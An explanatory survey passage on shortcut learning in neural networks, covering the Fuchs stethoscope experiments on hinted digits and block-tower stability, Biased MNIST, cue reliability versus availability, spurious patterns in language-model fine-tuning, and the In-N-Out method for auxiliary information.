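In the version of the digit task where the hint was in the image itself, Fuchs and colleagues used a network with a single encoder, and both the decoder and the stethoscope took its features as input.

At q = 1, a hint with ten values would be equivalent to the digit label, so the encoder could not hide one without hiding the other. The experiment therefore used 100 different hints, each of which stands for one digit. If each digit has ten hints, the encoder can keep the digit and drop the information about which of the ten hints appeared. The decoder still has the digit, and the stethoscope can do no better than a one-in-ten guess at the hint.

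This doesn't fully solve the problem, though. An encoder could convert the hint pixels into the digit they stand for and pass on only that digit. At q = 1, the stethoscope would do exactly as well on those features as on features from an encoder that used the handwriting. The difference is small even at q = 0.9, where the stethoscope could identify the hint 10% of the time if the digit came from the hint pixels and 9% of the time if it came from the handwriting. So when hints are nearly always right, the adversarial loss mainly makes the hint pixels harder to use and does little to push the encoder toward the handwriting.

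Across 20 runs for each setting, positive λ lowered test accuracy and moderately negative λ raised it. The rise implies that the hints were reducing the network's accuracy without the stethoscope. But the gains quickly disappeared as |λ| grew, and large values badly damaged performance on the main task. An encoder can always make the stethoscope fail by discarding everything about the image, including the digit. This could not happen with separate encoders.

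### Block towers

Block towers have a natural version of the hint, a visual cue that Fuchs and colleagues call local stability. A tower is locally stable if each block would balance alone on the one below. This is easier to judge by eye than global stability, but it doesn't determine whether the tower stands. A tower stands only if it is globally stable, meaning that wherever two blocks meet, the center of mass of everything above lies over the area of contact.

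For example, a tower of three identical blocks, each shifted 40% of a block's width to the right of the one below, is locally stable because each block's center lies over the block beneath it. But the tower falls because the shared center of mass of the upper two blocks is 60% of a width to the right of the bottom block's center, past the bottom block's edge at 50%. If the middle and top blocks are instead 60% and 20% to the right of the bottom block, the middle block would tip over if it were alone, but the top block moves the shared center back to 40%, so the tower stands.

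The images came from a simulator. The parent dataset, ShapeStacks, has about 20,000 stacks, half of them stable, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute (2019). Fuchs and colleagues made a variation with 4,000 towers, each rendered from 16 camera angles, and kept 15% of the data for testing. The towers are split equally among the four combinations of local and global stability. Local and global stability agree in the easy set and disagree in the hard set. The network was Inception-v4, a large image classifier that was then the best available for this task.

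Earlier researchers had covered up parts of such images to see which regions affected the network's prediction. In 80% of cases, the important region was around the place where the tower was unstable. This is weak evidence of physical understanding, because in towers that are both locally and globally unstable, the two faults are in the same place, so a network that used only the local cue would depend on the same region. Splitting the towers into easy and hard ones is a much stronger test, since predicting from the local cue would then be wrong for half of them.

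Fuchs and colleagues trained the network on all towers, on only easy ones, and on only hard ones. In each case they tested it on new towers of all four types.

| Type of tower | Set | Trained on all | Trained on easy | Trained on hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locally stable, stands | Easy | 99% | 98% | 35% |
| Locally unstable, falls | Easy | 97% | 97% | 66% |
| Locally stable, falls | Hard | 94% | 65% | 67% |
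| Locally unstable, stands | Hard | 94% | 68% | 34% |
| Average of the four | Both | 96% | 82% | 51% |

The averages in the last row are the figures people usually quote from this experiment, but they hide most of what happened.

### Training on easy towers

In the easy set, the local cue is a hint with q = 1. The network trained on the easy set did nearly as well on new easy towers as the network trained on everything, but it got about a third of the hard towers wrong, 13 times its error rate on easy ones.

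Part of this gap could arise because hard towers are harder to judge, whatever the network has learned. The network trained on all towers had no reason to use the local cue, which was right only half the time in its training data, yet its error rate was 6% on hard towers and 2% on easy ones. Fuchs and colleagues take this as a sign that the cue influenced that network too, but difficulty could explain it just as well. Comparing the two networks on the same hard towers controls for difficulty. Accuracy on these towers fell from 94% to about 66% when the training data no longer contained towers on which the cue misleads. The smaller training set is unlikely to be the main reason, because accuracy on easy towers hardly changed.

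However, the network did more than copy the cue. The cue is always wrong on the hard towers, so pure copying would have scored 0% on them. The network scored 66%, roughly what it would get by following the cue on a third of the hard towers and judging the rest about as well as the easy ones. So it learned a good deal that the shortcut doesn't explain, even though every training example was consistent with the shortcut. This is likely because the network has to work out local stability from the picture, whereas the digit hint is a ready-made label. Working out local stability takes much of the same visual skill as working out whether the tower stands.

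The 82% average also depends on the test set, in which the cue is wrong for half of the towers. If it were wrong for only one in ten, the same network would score about 94%. Nobody knows how often the cue would be wrong for towers that people build. A set in which it is always wrong is an artificial extreme, so accuracy on that set can't be used to predict how much accuracy a network would lose in use.

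### Training on hard towers

The 51% looks like the same failure in reverse. In the hard set, the local cue is always wrong, so a network could learn the reversed rule, "if every block would balance alone, the tower falls". That network would score near 100% on hard towers and near 0% on easy ones, averaging about 50%.

The scores for each type of tower rule this out. The network was also right on about half of the new hard towers, the kind it had trained on. Its accuracy was about 66% for towers that fall and 34% for towers that stand, whatever their local stability, which means it predicted a fall about two-thirds of the time for every type of tower. It hadn't learned the reversed cue, or anything else that worked on new towers.

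Fuchs and colleagues attribute this breakdown to misleading visual cues, and they conclude that a negative correlation between local and global stability makes the task much harder. The second claim fits the results better. One possible explanation is that simple features, such as how crooked a tower looks overall, correlate with both kinds of instability. In the easy set, these features predict the right answer. In the hard set, the towers that stand contain a badly placed block and the towers that fall lean as a whole, so crookedness separates them poorly, and the network has no easy first step toward the solution. Whatever the explanation, the network failed to learn the task, so this result should not count as evidence that networks copy hints.

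### Adding a finer label

The stethoscope in auxiliary mode fixed most of this failure. Fuchs and colleagues again trained the main network on hard towers only, but had the stethoscope predict the contact between two blocks at which a tower gives way. With positive λ, the encoder had to learn features that reveal this location. Accuracy rose from 51% to 90%. The 51% is the average over all four types of tower, and the 90% probably is too, since they evaluated the network on all of them. The improvement was substantial for λ between 0.5 and 16. Smaller values made too little difference, and much larger ones brought accuracy back to chance because the extra task outweighed the main one.

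A tower with a fault falls, so the fault's location would have been a perfect hint for the network to copy if it had been an input. As an output, it gave the network much more detailed feedback than the label "stands" or "falls" alone. But the benefit depended on which label the stethoscope predicted. When Fuchs and colleagues trained the main network on easy towers and used the auxiliary mode to predict local stability instead, accuracy on easy towers rose slightly and accuracy on hard towers fell.

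The analytic mode gives some guidance on whether a label will help or harm, before the label is used in training. Fuchs and colleagues attached stethoscopes with λ = 0 to many layers of a network trained on global stability. Global stability and the location of the fault became steadily easier to read off in later layers. Local stability was easiest to read shortly before the end and then became harder. They took this as a sign that local stability was a nuisance and that the location was useful, but they caution that this pattern is specific to Inception-v4.

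The network also doesn't necessarily use the cue just because a stethoscope can read it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, add that fine-tuning a network or attaching a powerful probe can change the features being measured, which makes it hard to separate learned physics from statistical shortcuts. At λ = 0 the stethoscope leaves the main network unchanged, and Fuchs and colleagues gave it the same capacity at every layer to make the comparison fair. But the evidence that the network relied on local stability comes from its errors on hard towers, not from the stethoscope.

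### Suppressing the cue

The adversarial mode addressed the opposite problem, in which the network trained on easy towers relied too much on the local cue. The stethoscope predicted local stability with a negative λ. Accuracy on hard towers rose from 66% to 88%, while accuracy on easy towers stayed high. The 66% and 88% are for hard towers alone, so they aren't comparable with the 51% and 90% above. The network trained on all towers had scored 94% on hard ones, so the adversarial stethoscope closed nearly four-fifths of the gap.

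It did so with information that the original network never had. The main network received global labels for easy towers only, but the stethoscope trained on images of all four types, with their local labels. The other types were necessary because local and global stability have the same label in the easy set, so suppressing one would suppress the other, as with the digit hints at q = 1. Fuchs and colleagues present this setup as a hypothetical case in which local labels are cheaper to get than global ones. The extra images alone can't explain the gain, since the auxiliary mode used the same images and lowered accuracy on hard towers.

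Increasing the stethoscope's strength, |λ|, helped up to about 10. Beyond that, performance on the main task fell and the network's predictions began to correlate more with local stability again. The flipped labels caused trouble here because the encoder can push the stethoscope's accuracy below 50% only by extracting the local cue it was supposed to lose and using it to signal the wrong label. Finding a good λ also requires some hard towers with global labels, because accuracy on easy towers is nearly the same whether or not the network relies on the cue.

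The method also requires that somebody has already identified the cue. Fuchs describes the general setting as one in which the property to ignore has labels during training, at least for some examples. Designers can supply these labels for a hint they added themselves, but a stethoscope would have no label to predict for a mark in an X-ray that nobody had noticed.

Adversarial training doesn't erase the cue either. Fuchs and colleagues froze the main network after 120 epochs (passes through the training data) of adversarial training and kept training the stethoscope. It soon predicted local stability as well as a stethoscope on a network trained without the adversarial step. They concluded that the encoder had retained the information but kept changing how it was represented, so neither the stethoscope nor the decoder could rely on it. A new decoder trained on those frozen features, with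 only easy towers as examples, might well start using the cue again.

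## Controlled experiments on how the strength of a cue changes what a model learns

The digit task varied the reliability of one hint that was as easy to use as possible. Other experiments use cues that are harder to read, are right only slightly more often than chance, or appear in only a few training examples. Together they test whether a network relies more on cues that are more reliable or easier to learn, and whether the effect of a reliable cue depends on when in training it is reliable.

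### Hints made by adding noise to the answer

The quality of the camera-position hints in Lamy-Poirier and Xu depends on the size of the noise. These hints have no rate of agreement, because a noisy position is never exactly right. In the main experiments, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with about 1 for the camera positions in a scene.

Lamy-Poirier and Xu built two kinds of network. The Hinted Embedding network receives the hint alongside the features extracted from the image. The Hinted Residual network also adds the hint to its output, so it only has to predict how far and in which direction to move from the hint. At test time, both networks started from random hints and used each prediction as the next hint. The table gives median errors in position and angle, averaged over scenes.

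| Test images | Image only | Hinted Embedding | Hinted Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outdoor landmarks | 2.76 m, 4.30° | 2.50 m, 4.70° | 2.62 m, 3.78° |
| Indoor scenes | 0.230 m, 9.13° | 0.247 m, 9.95° | 0.215 m, 8.51° |
| Simulated aerial views | 1,440 m, 1.53° | 1,361 m, 1.16° | 640 m, 1.44° |

The Embedding network's good outdoor average comes mostly from one large courtyard. In most of the other scenes, the Embedding network did no better than the image-only network.

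When the noise in the training hints was close to zero, the networks did almost perfectly in training by copying the hint, but did poorly at test time. Lamy-Poirier and Xu also warned that hints too far from the truth would not help the network choose between similar-looking places, but this mattered less in practice. The Residual network still beat the image-only network when its training hints carried little information, and the Embedding network even did better with uninformative hints than with informative ones.

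A simple calculation shows why random hints at test time did so little harm. Suppose the image alone gives an estimate with an error of typical size s, the training hints have an error of typical size σ, and the two errors are independent. The best weighted average then puts a weight of

w = s² / (s² + σ²)

on the hint and 1 − w on the image estimate. If the output becomes the next hint, each round multiplies the influence of the first hint by w. With s and σ both at 0.3, w is 0.5, and five rounds leave 3% of the first hint's error. With σ at 0.03, w is 0.99, and even 100 rounds leave 37%. A network that copies its hint has w = 1 and never leaves its starting point.

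In this calculation the rounds end at the image estimate, which explains why random hints are harmless but not why the hinted networks did better than the image-only one. The extra gain probably comes from ambiguous scenes like the two identical hills. That would fit the large improvement on aerial views, which contain many repeated patterns. Lamy-Poirier and Xu credit the repeated refinement more than the hints. Such refinement requires an answer that the network can approach in steps, which isn't possible with a digit label.

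### Cues that are nearly always right

Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, introduced Biased MNIST, a dataset in which the cue is the background color of a handwritten digit. Each digit is assigned its own color. A training image gets that color with probability q and one of the other nine colors otherwise. They trained a small convolutional network at four values of q and tested it on images colored as in training and on images with random colors.

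| q | Conflict images among 60,000 | Accuracy, training color scheme | Accuracy, random colors | Implied accuracy on conflict images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.990 | About 600 | 100% | 89.1% | 88% |
| 0.995 | About 300 | 100% | 72.1% | 69% |
| 0.997 | About 180 | 100% | 33.4% | 26% |
| 0.999 | About 60 | 100% | 10.4% | Under 1% |

The last column assumes that the network was right on the one test image in ten whose random color happened to match. Nearly the whole collapse happens within one percentage point of q, and the ordinary test shows no sign of it. (A network that could see only colors also scored 100% at q = 0.99, where copying the color should get 1% of the images wrong. The colors in that test therefore probably always matched.)

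As in the digit task with separate hints, the images are clear enough that the failure must come from how the network learns. Going from q = 0.99 to q = 0.999 cuts the number of conflict images tenfold. The gradient that remains for the image once the network has learned to copy also falls about tenfold. In the two-class calculation, this gradient was 2q(1 − q). Because the training set was always the same size, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of conflict images from the effect of their share.

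### Cues that are barely better than chance

Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023), in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, noted that the cue agreed with the label at least 80% of the time in common earlier benchmarks, and tested levels from 52% to 80% instead. Their cue was a colored square at the edge of the image, covering about 8% of it. One color appeared mostly with one class and a second color mostly with the other. They used nine two-class tasks built from ImageNet photographs, such as constructions against insects, with 2,400 training images each, and a skin cancer task with 6,128.

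As q rose, performance improved on test images that kept the color scheme and fell on images that used the same colors differently. Both changes followed a straight line on a log-odds scale, starting from the lowest levels. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because the log-odds of a two-class hint, log[q/(1 − q)], rise almost in a straight line from 0.08 at q = 0.52 to 1.39 at q = 0.8.

The results of Bissoto and colleagues support the claim that there is no threshold below which a cue is safe, but not their broader conclusion that weak cues are the most problematic. A single cue at 52% does little damage. They worry that a real dataset may contain many weak cues that add up, which seems plausible, but they planted only one at a time.

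They also found that the networks had learned to recognize the objects. On ImageNet, the fitted slopes of performance against q had magnitudes of about 1.2 when the test squares used the training colors, but only 0.13 when there were no squares and 0.14 when the squares had new colors. So the networks followed the training colors when they were present and did nearly as well as unbiased networks when they were absent. This seems to conflict with gradient starvation, in which an easy cue stops a network from learning the harder feature.

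A later experiment covers enough of the range to reconcile the two. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid textures over photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten object classes. Each class had its own texture, and a fraction q of the images carried the texture that matched their class. In one part of the study, they trained only a simple classifier on top of existing, fixed image representations. The table shows averages over seven representations, six from pretrained networks and one of raw pixels.

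| q | Accuracy, textures as in training | Accuracy on conflict images | Conflict images on which the answer follows the texture | Accuracy, texture removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| 0.25 | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 66.1% |
| 0.50 | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% |
| 0.75 | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |

As q rose to 0.75, the classifier relied more on the texture but lost little accuracy when the texture was absent. At q = 1, accuracy without the texture fell to 35.6%. Bissoto and colleagues stopped at 80%, where a network using only the color would still misclassify a fifth of the training images. Their result holds for that range and doesn't extend to cues that are always right.

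Accuracy on conflict images starts to fall at a much lower q here than in Biased MNIST, where the network still got about 88% of them right at q = 0.99. CIFAR-10 objects are harder to recognize than digits, at least from these features, and the best predictor follows a cue more often when the image is more ambiguous. When Park and colleagues degraded the training images but left the texture fully predictive, accuracy on conflict images was 5.6%, even lower than with clear images.

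### Cues that are reliable but rare

Every image in Bissoto and colleagues' data had a square, and its color often indicated the wrong class. Yang and colleagues studied the reverse case, a cue that very rarely appears but always accompanies the same class. Networks generally learned noise patterns spread over the whole image more easily than small marks, and they learned the strongest of these patterns from one to three examples.

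They measured the harm by adding the pattern to test images from the other classes. The strongest patterns lowered accuracy even in networks trained without them, so only the additional drop in networks trained with the pattern is due to learning. That additional drop began when around 10 to 100 training images contained the pattern, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the data.

Yang and colleagues then tested naturally occurring cues, using photographs of sixty kinds of object in six settings, such as autumn, grass or water. They removed one setting from the training data, then put back a few of its images, all showing the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, adding ten such images significantly changed how often a pretrained network mistook other objects in that setting for this kind. In the other four it did not, so natural cues differ in how easily a network learns them. These experiments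 also show that q alone describes a cue poorly, because two cues can both be right every time they appear even if one is in every image and the other is in only ten.

### Language models trained on spurious patterns

More spurious data does not always lower accuracy. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models of three sizes on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples followed a spurious pattern. They compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains it to favor the better answer in a pair. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains it on single answers marked as good or bad. The table shows each method's accuracy with 10% and then 90% spurious data, averaged over the three models.

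| Pattern in the training data | SFT | DPO | KTO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math: correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Math: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a text: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions on a text: answers come from the last 70% of it | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
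| Questions on a text: the preferred reply is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

In ten of the fifteen comparisons accuracy changed by 2.5 points or less, and in one it rose by more than ten. But most of these patterns are in the answers, whereas a hint is in the input, so a model that learns to mention a date can still answer the question correctly. The largest drop comes from the last row, where the training data directly taught the models not to answer. Shuieh and colleagues tested on a broader range of questions and not on conflict examples, so a model could have learned a pattern without losing any accuracy. Their results don't contradict the image experiments, which measured something else.

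They also suggest that preference training is more robust in math and that supervised fine-tuning is better for questions about a text. The comparison can't settle this because the training settings differed. The supervised runs made three passes through the data instead of one and used a learning rate four to seven times as high. Supervised fine-tuning probably changed the models more as a result, which could explain its larger changes in results even if both methods treat spurious patterns the same way.

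### Which of two cues wins

A network can favor one cue over another even when both predict the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on pictures of objects with ten possible shapes, textures and colors. They measured how well a linear classifier could read each property from a network's upper layers, before and after training. In the untrained networks, color was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. When color and shape each completely determined the label, the trained networks represented color much better than shape. When shape and texture each determined it, the networks favored shape. In one of the networks, the less favored property was even harder to read in some layers than before training.

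Hermann and Lampinen next made one property always match the label and let a second agree with it at rates from 10% to 90%. Until agreement reached 90%, a classifier could extract the second property from the network's features about equally well at each rate, and usually less well than before training. Bissoto and colleagues, however, found effects from 52% upward. One likely reason is that Hermann and Lampinen's first property always gave the right label, so the second added nothing, whereas small training sets of natural photographs leave many images ambiguous. Bissoto and colleagues also measured the networks' answers rather than their features.

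In another experiment, the first 16 bits of a 32-bit input contained an easy cue that one linear layer could extract, and the other 16 contained a hard cue that required at least one hidden layer. The hard cue was right 90% of the time, but a five-layer network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue was right only 80% of the time. The network had only 256 training examples. On the description-length account, small datasets favor simple rules, so more data could reverse this result.

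In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it. They generated data from two features and made one more available by scaling it up. They compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data, so that sensible use of a correlated feature would not count as a bias. The more predictive feature was right 90% of the time, but networks preferred the other one when it was scaled up enough. Deeper networks were more biased toward the more available feature. In a version with images, a network relied too much on the color of a large circle, although the color of a smaller square was more predictive.

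Linear models had almost no such bias, although Puli and colleagues' linear model failed. That model could memorize the conflict examples from noise, whereas Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained no separate noise to memorize, because all hundred numbers in each input were computed from the two features.

However, predictivity and availability are not fully independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures how available a cue is to a network and reports that availability rises with the cue's correlation with the label. An experiment that raises q therefore also makes the cue easier to learn. Holding q fixed and changing only how visible the cue is gives a cleaner test, which Park and colleagues did by varying the strength of the texture. At q = 1, accuracy on conflict images was 28.2% with the faintest texture and 7.8% with the strongest. Some of that drop occurs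 because a strong texture hides the object, since accuracy also fell from 70.4% to 52.0% at q = 0.1, where the texture carries no information. But the share of conflict images on which the classifier followed the texture rose from 60.3% to 90.3% at q = 1, and only from 3.3% to 5.6% at q = 0.1.

In medical images, the kind of cue also affects how strong the correlation must be before the problem becomes visible. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared methods for suppressing shortcuts on test data where the correlation was reversed. Differences between the methods became noticeable at lower correlations when the cue was the patient's sex in chest X-rays than when it was an artificial one in digits or eye scans. This evidence is indirect because the comparison measured how much the methods helped, not how much the networks depended on the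 cue.

### Feature strength

Experiments on text have given each cue a single score for how strongly models tend to rely on it. They covered 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and true or false. The features were tested in pairs, and the two features in a pair always agreed in the training data. For instance, all the Spanish passages could be code and all the English ones prose, and the model had to sort them into two unnamed classes. Testing the model on Spanish prose and English code then showed which feature it had learned. Both features were always right in training, so reliability can't explain why the model learned one rather than the other.

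One method fine-tuned the whole model, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model. The other trained a probe, which is a linear classifier on the model's internal activations. For both methods, a simple rule predicted the outcome well:

average log-odds in favor of feature A over feature B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' strengths predicts which one a model learns. With strengths fitted to all the other pairs, this prediction was correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Language was stronger than code. Lying and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest features. A lie detector could therefore easily learn to detect style instead of lying if the lies in its training data also differed in style.

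A feature's strength depends on the training method as well as the text. The features ranked somewhat differently under probing and fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.63. For probes, a feature's strength closely followed how far it shifted the model's average activations. This relation was weaker for fine-tuning, perhaps because a fine-tuned model can learn to detect one telling word. Making the losing feature more blatant, for example by making every sentence of a passage false, moved fine-tuned models by 3.7 in log-odds on average and probes by only 0.2.

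When one feature was clearly stronger, models also came to rely on the same feature whether they were trained with DPO or supervised fine-tuning, so the training method may matter less than it appears to in Shuieh and colleagues' table. When the training data included conflict examples labeled by the weaker feature, the number of these examples mattered more than their share of the data. If this is also true of images, the network in Biased MNIST failed at q = 0.999 because it had only about 60 conflict images, and it would have done better with a larger dataset at the same q. These results need some caution because AI agents carried out most of the work, and the person who directed it thought that at least one of the conclusions was probably wrong.

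### When the cue is reliable

When LaBonte and Muthukumar held the share of conflict examples constant, the neurons in their simulated network that first learned the easy cue kept it, and a separate group of neurons learned the real signal. So the order in which a network learns features matters within a single training run, even if the data never change.

Park and colleagues changed the data during training. Their task had four shapes and four textures, and the label was the shape. A small convolutional network trained in the ordinary way, on textures that strongly matched the shapes, classified 89.4% of matched images and 5.6% of conflict images correctly. When training began with random textures, the scores were 87.7% and 81.2%. The early phase prevented most of the failure on conflict images and lowered accuracy on matched images by 1.7 percentage points.

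On CIFAR-10 the benefit was short-lived. Park and colleagues first trained whole networks at different values of q, then fine-tuned them on data with a highly predictive texture. The table gives accuracy on conflict images, averaged over two kinds of network.

| q in the early phase | Before fine-tuning | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
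| 0.50 | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column of results shows again that dependence rises with reliability. It is not evidence about timing, because these networks had seen only one value of q. The effect of timing appears in the next column, where a single epoch of fine-tuning removed most of the difference. After 48 epochs, every network followed the texture on every conflict image.

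The results probably differ from those on the shape task because the CIFAR-10 networks had learned the main task less well before the cue became reliable. A network that already recognizes shapes makes few errors, so little gradient remains for learning the texture, a case of gradient starvation that favors the real feature. The best CIFAR-10 networks still got most conflict images wrong before fine-tuning, so learning the texture quickly reduced a large loss. Park and colleagues conclude that designers have to keep a cue unreliable throughout training, since an early phase without it gives no lasting protection.

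## Real data in which extra information is used as an input

In the experiments so far, researchers planted the cue and chose how often it was right, but they don't control how well climate records or a doctor's orders predict the label. Xie and colleagues trained networks with and without such information and tested both on places or people unlike those in the training data. They also proved, for a simple linear model, when the extra information helps and when it can hurt.

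### A hidden influence on the label

In the linear model, x is the real input (a satellite image, say), y is a numerical target such as crop yield, and z is the extra information. The target depends partly on w, a small set of features computed from x, and partly on u, hidden influences that leave no trace in x. Soil quality might be one. The extra information depends on both:

w = Bx

y = a·w + b·u + ε

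z = Aw + Cu

The capital letters are fixed matrices, a and b are fixed weights, and ε is noise with variance σ². The hidden u is independent of x and has mean zero. The extra information is useful because it contains some information about u, which x does not.

A model that receives only x can't achieve a mean squared error below σ_u² + σ², where σ_u² is the variance that u contributes to y. A model that also receives z can work out u by subtracting the part of z that x explains, provided z has as many dimensions as u. Its error then approaches σ² as the number of labeled examples grows. So if u affects y, auxiliary inputs lower in-distribution error once the training set is large enough (Proposition 1).

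Out of distribution, a model given the extra inputs z can do worse than one without them. The proof uses a single input number x and two extra numbers, z₁ = x + u₁ and z₂ = u₂. The target is y = x + u₁ + ε = z₁ + ε, so the ideal model copies z₁ and gives z₂ a weight of zero. Because the training labels are noisy, the fitted weight on z₂ is typically off by about 0.02 with σ = 1 and 10,000 examples. This hardly matters in training, where z₂ stays between −1 and 1. But if z₂ ranges evenly from −100 to 100 at test time, it adds about 1.3 to the mean squared error. Ignoring z adds only about 0.33, the error from leaving out u₁.

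This is Example 1, which shows that for every number of training examples, auxiliary inputs do more harm than good on some test distribution. But that distribution depends on the number of examples. With a million examples, z₂ would have to range ten times as widely to do the same harm. For any fixed range, enough data makes the model with z better again.

More data would not help with a hint that becomes random, because the hint's relation to the label has changed. In Example 1, by contrast, y depends on x and z in the same way everywhere, and the harm comes from unusually large values of z, which amplify small errors in the weights. Xie and colleagues describe the danger more broadly, as a change in the relationship between auxiliary inputs and target, but their proof doesn't require such a change.

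### Predicting the information instead

When z is an auxiliary output, the model first learns to predict it from x on unlabeled data. Since u is independent of x, the best prediction of z uses only w, so the model learns which combinations of the input numbers make up w. It then needs the labeled data only to learn how w relates to y.

Theorem 1 states that this never raises expected out-of-distribution error above that of the model trained on x alone, whatever the test distribution. Both models treat u as noise, but the one that starts from w has fewer weights to estimate. If x contains 100 numbers and w contains 5, its estimation error on data like the training data is about a twentieth as large. On other data the reduction varies, but the proof shows it can't be negative for any test input, because going through w removes some directions of error and adds none.

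The guarantee relies on the strong assumptions that unlabeled data is unlimited, everything is linear, and x affects y only through the same features w that affect z. It also compares auxiliary outputs only with using no extra information, so it does not imply that auxiliary outputs beat auxiliary inputs.

### Cropland, land cover and faces

Xie and colleagues tested all this with neural networks on three tasks.

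In the cropland task, the network receives a small color satellite image and predicts whether most of the area is cropland. The extra information is the location's coordinates and three vegetation-related bands from the same satellite image. About 7,000 labeled examples came from Iowa, Missouri and Illinois, and the out-of-distribution test used Indiana and Kentucky.

In the land cover task, the network classifies a place into one of six types, such as grassland or savanna, from satellite measurements taken over time. The extra information is climate data, including temperature, rainfall and soil type. About 16,000 labeled examples came from outside Africa, and the test examples came from Africa.

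The third task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The network learns to predict a binary gender label from 2,000 labeled examples, and the extra information is seven attributes of the person, including baldness, a mustache and heavy makeup. In the out-of-distribution images, the person wears a hat.

| Task | Test data | Real input only | Extra information as input | Extra information as output | In-N-Out |
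| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cropland | In-distribution | 94.5% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| Cropland | Out-of-distribution | 90.3% | 84.2% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Land cover | In-distribution | 75.9% | 76.6% | 72.5% | 77.4% |
| Land cover | Out-of-distribution | 58.3% | 54.8% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| CelebA | In-distribution | 90.5% | 92.4% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| CelebA | Out-of-distribution | 72.6% | 77.4% | 77.7% | 79.4% |

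On both satellite tasks, the extra inputs raised in-distribution accuracy by less than one point and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy by several points. Anyone choosing between the two networks by in-distribution accuracy would have picked the one that did worse in new regions. The figures are averages over five training runs. For cropland, the 90% intervals are well apart, although accuracy with auxiliary inputs varied a lot between runs (84.2% ± 4.2). For land cover, the intervals overlap slightly, so the 3.5-point drop is less certain.

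On CelebA, the extra inputs improved accuracy on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution test data. Xie and colleagues think this is because the attributes are robust, since a mustache means the same thing whether or not the person is wearing a hat. They also trained networks with 100 random sets of attributes, and those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy (correlation 0.72). But when they added 15 attributes one at a time, some additions raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

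The design may also have helped. On CelebA, a network was first trained on images alone, and then a simple classifier was fitted to its output and the attributes. The image network had finished learning before the attributes were added, so gradient starvation could not affect it. On the satellite tasks, the network received both kinds of input from the start.

### Removing the coordinates

In the cropland experiment, the coordinates account for both the small accuracy gain in the training states and the large loss elsewhere. When Xie and colleagues removed the coordinates and kept the vegetation bands, in-distribution accuracy fell back to about the level of the image-only network, but out-of-distribution accuracy was 1.5 points higher than that network's.

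Coordinates help a network interpolate. If most labeled places around a point in Iowa are cropland, that point probably is too. But most of Indiana and Kentucky lies farther east than any place in the training states, so the network had to apply what it had learned about longitude to values outside its training data. This is more like Example 1 than like a hint that becomes random. The vegetation bands measure properties of the plants themselves, which are more likely to have the same meaning across a state border.

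### The In-N-Out algorithm

Auxiliary inputs do best near the training data and auxiliary outputs do best away from it. In-N-Out combines them in three steps:

1. Train a model on the labeled data with the extra information as an input.
2. Train a second model to predict the extra information from the real input, using unlabeled data from both the training and the test distribution.
3. Use the first model to label the unlabeled in-distribution examples, then fine-tune the second model on these and on the original labeled data.

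The finished model doesn't take the extra information as an input. It learns from the first model's answers only on in-distribution data, where those answers are most reliable. In the linear model, the effect of u on the labels is noise to a model that receives only x, so that model estimates the weights on w less precisely. The first model can account for u, so the labels it produces give a better estimate of those weights. Theorem 2 shows that when u affects the labels and the remaining label noise is small enough, In-N-Out has, with high probability, only a small fraction of the avoidable out-of-distribution error that auxiliary outputs alone would have.

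In-N-Out had the highest out-of-distribution accuracy of the four methods on all three tasks. Having the finished model label all the unlabeled data and then train again on those labels raised land cover accuracy in Africa from 61.5% to 62.6%. A land cover network trained with ten times as many labeled examples reached 80.5% in-distribution accuracy, and In-N-Out closed 62% of the gap between the auxiliary-outputs model and that network.

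Part of the gain comes from having unlabeled data from the test region. In a smaller land cover experiment, Xie and colleagues varied only which unlabeled examples they used in the second step. Accuracy in Africa was 57.7% with examples from outside Africa, 59.3% with African examples and 59.8% with a mix. The table's comparison between inputs and outputs is uneven because the network with auxiliary inputs had no African data.

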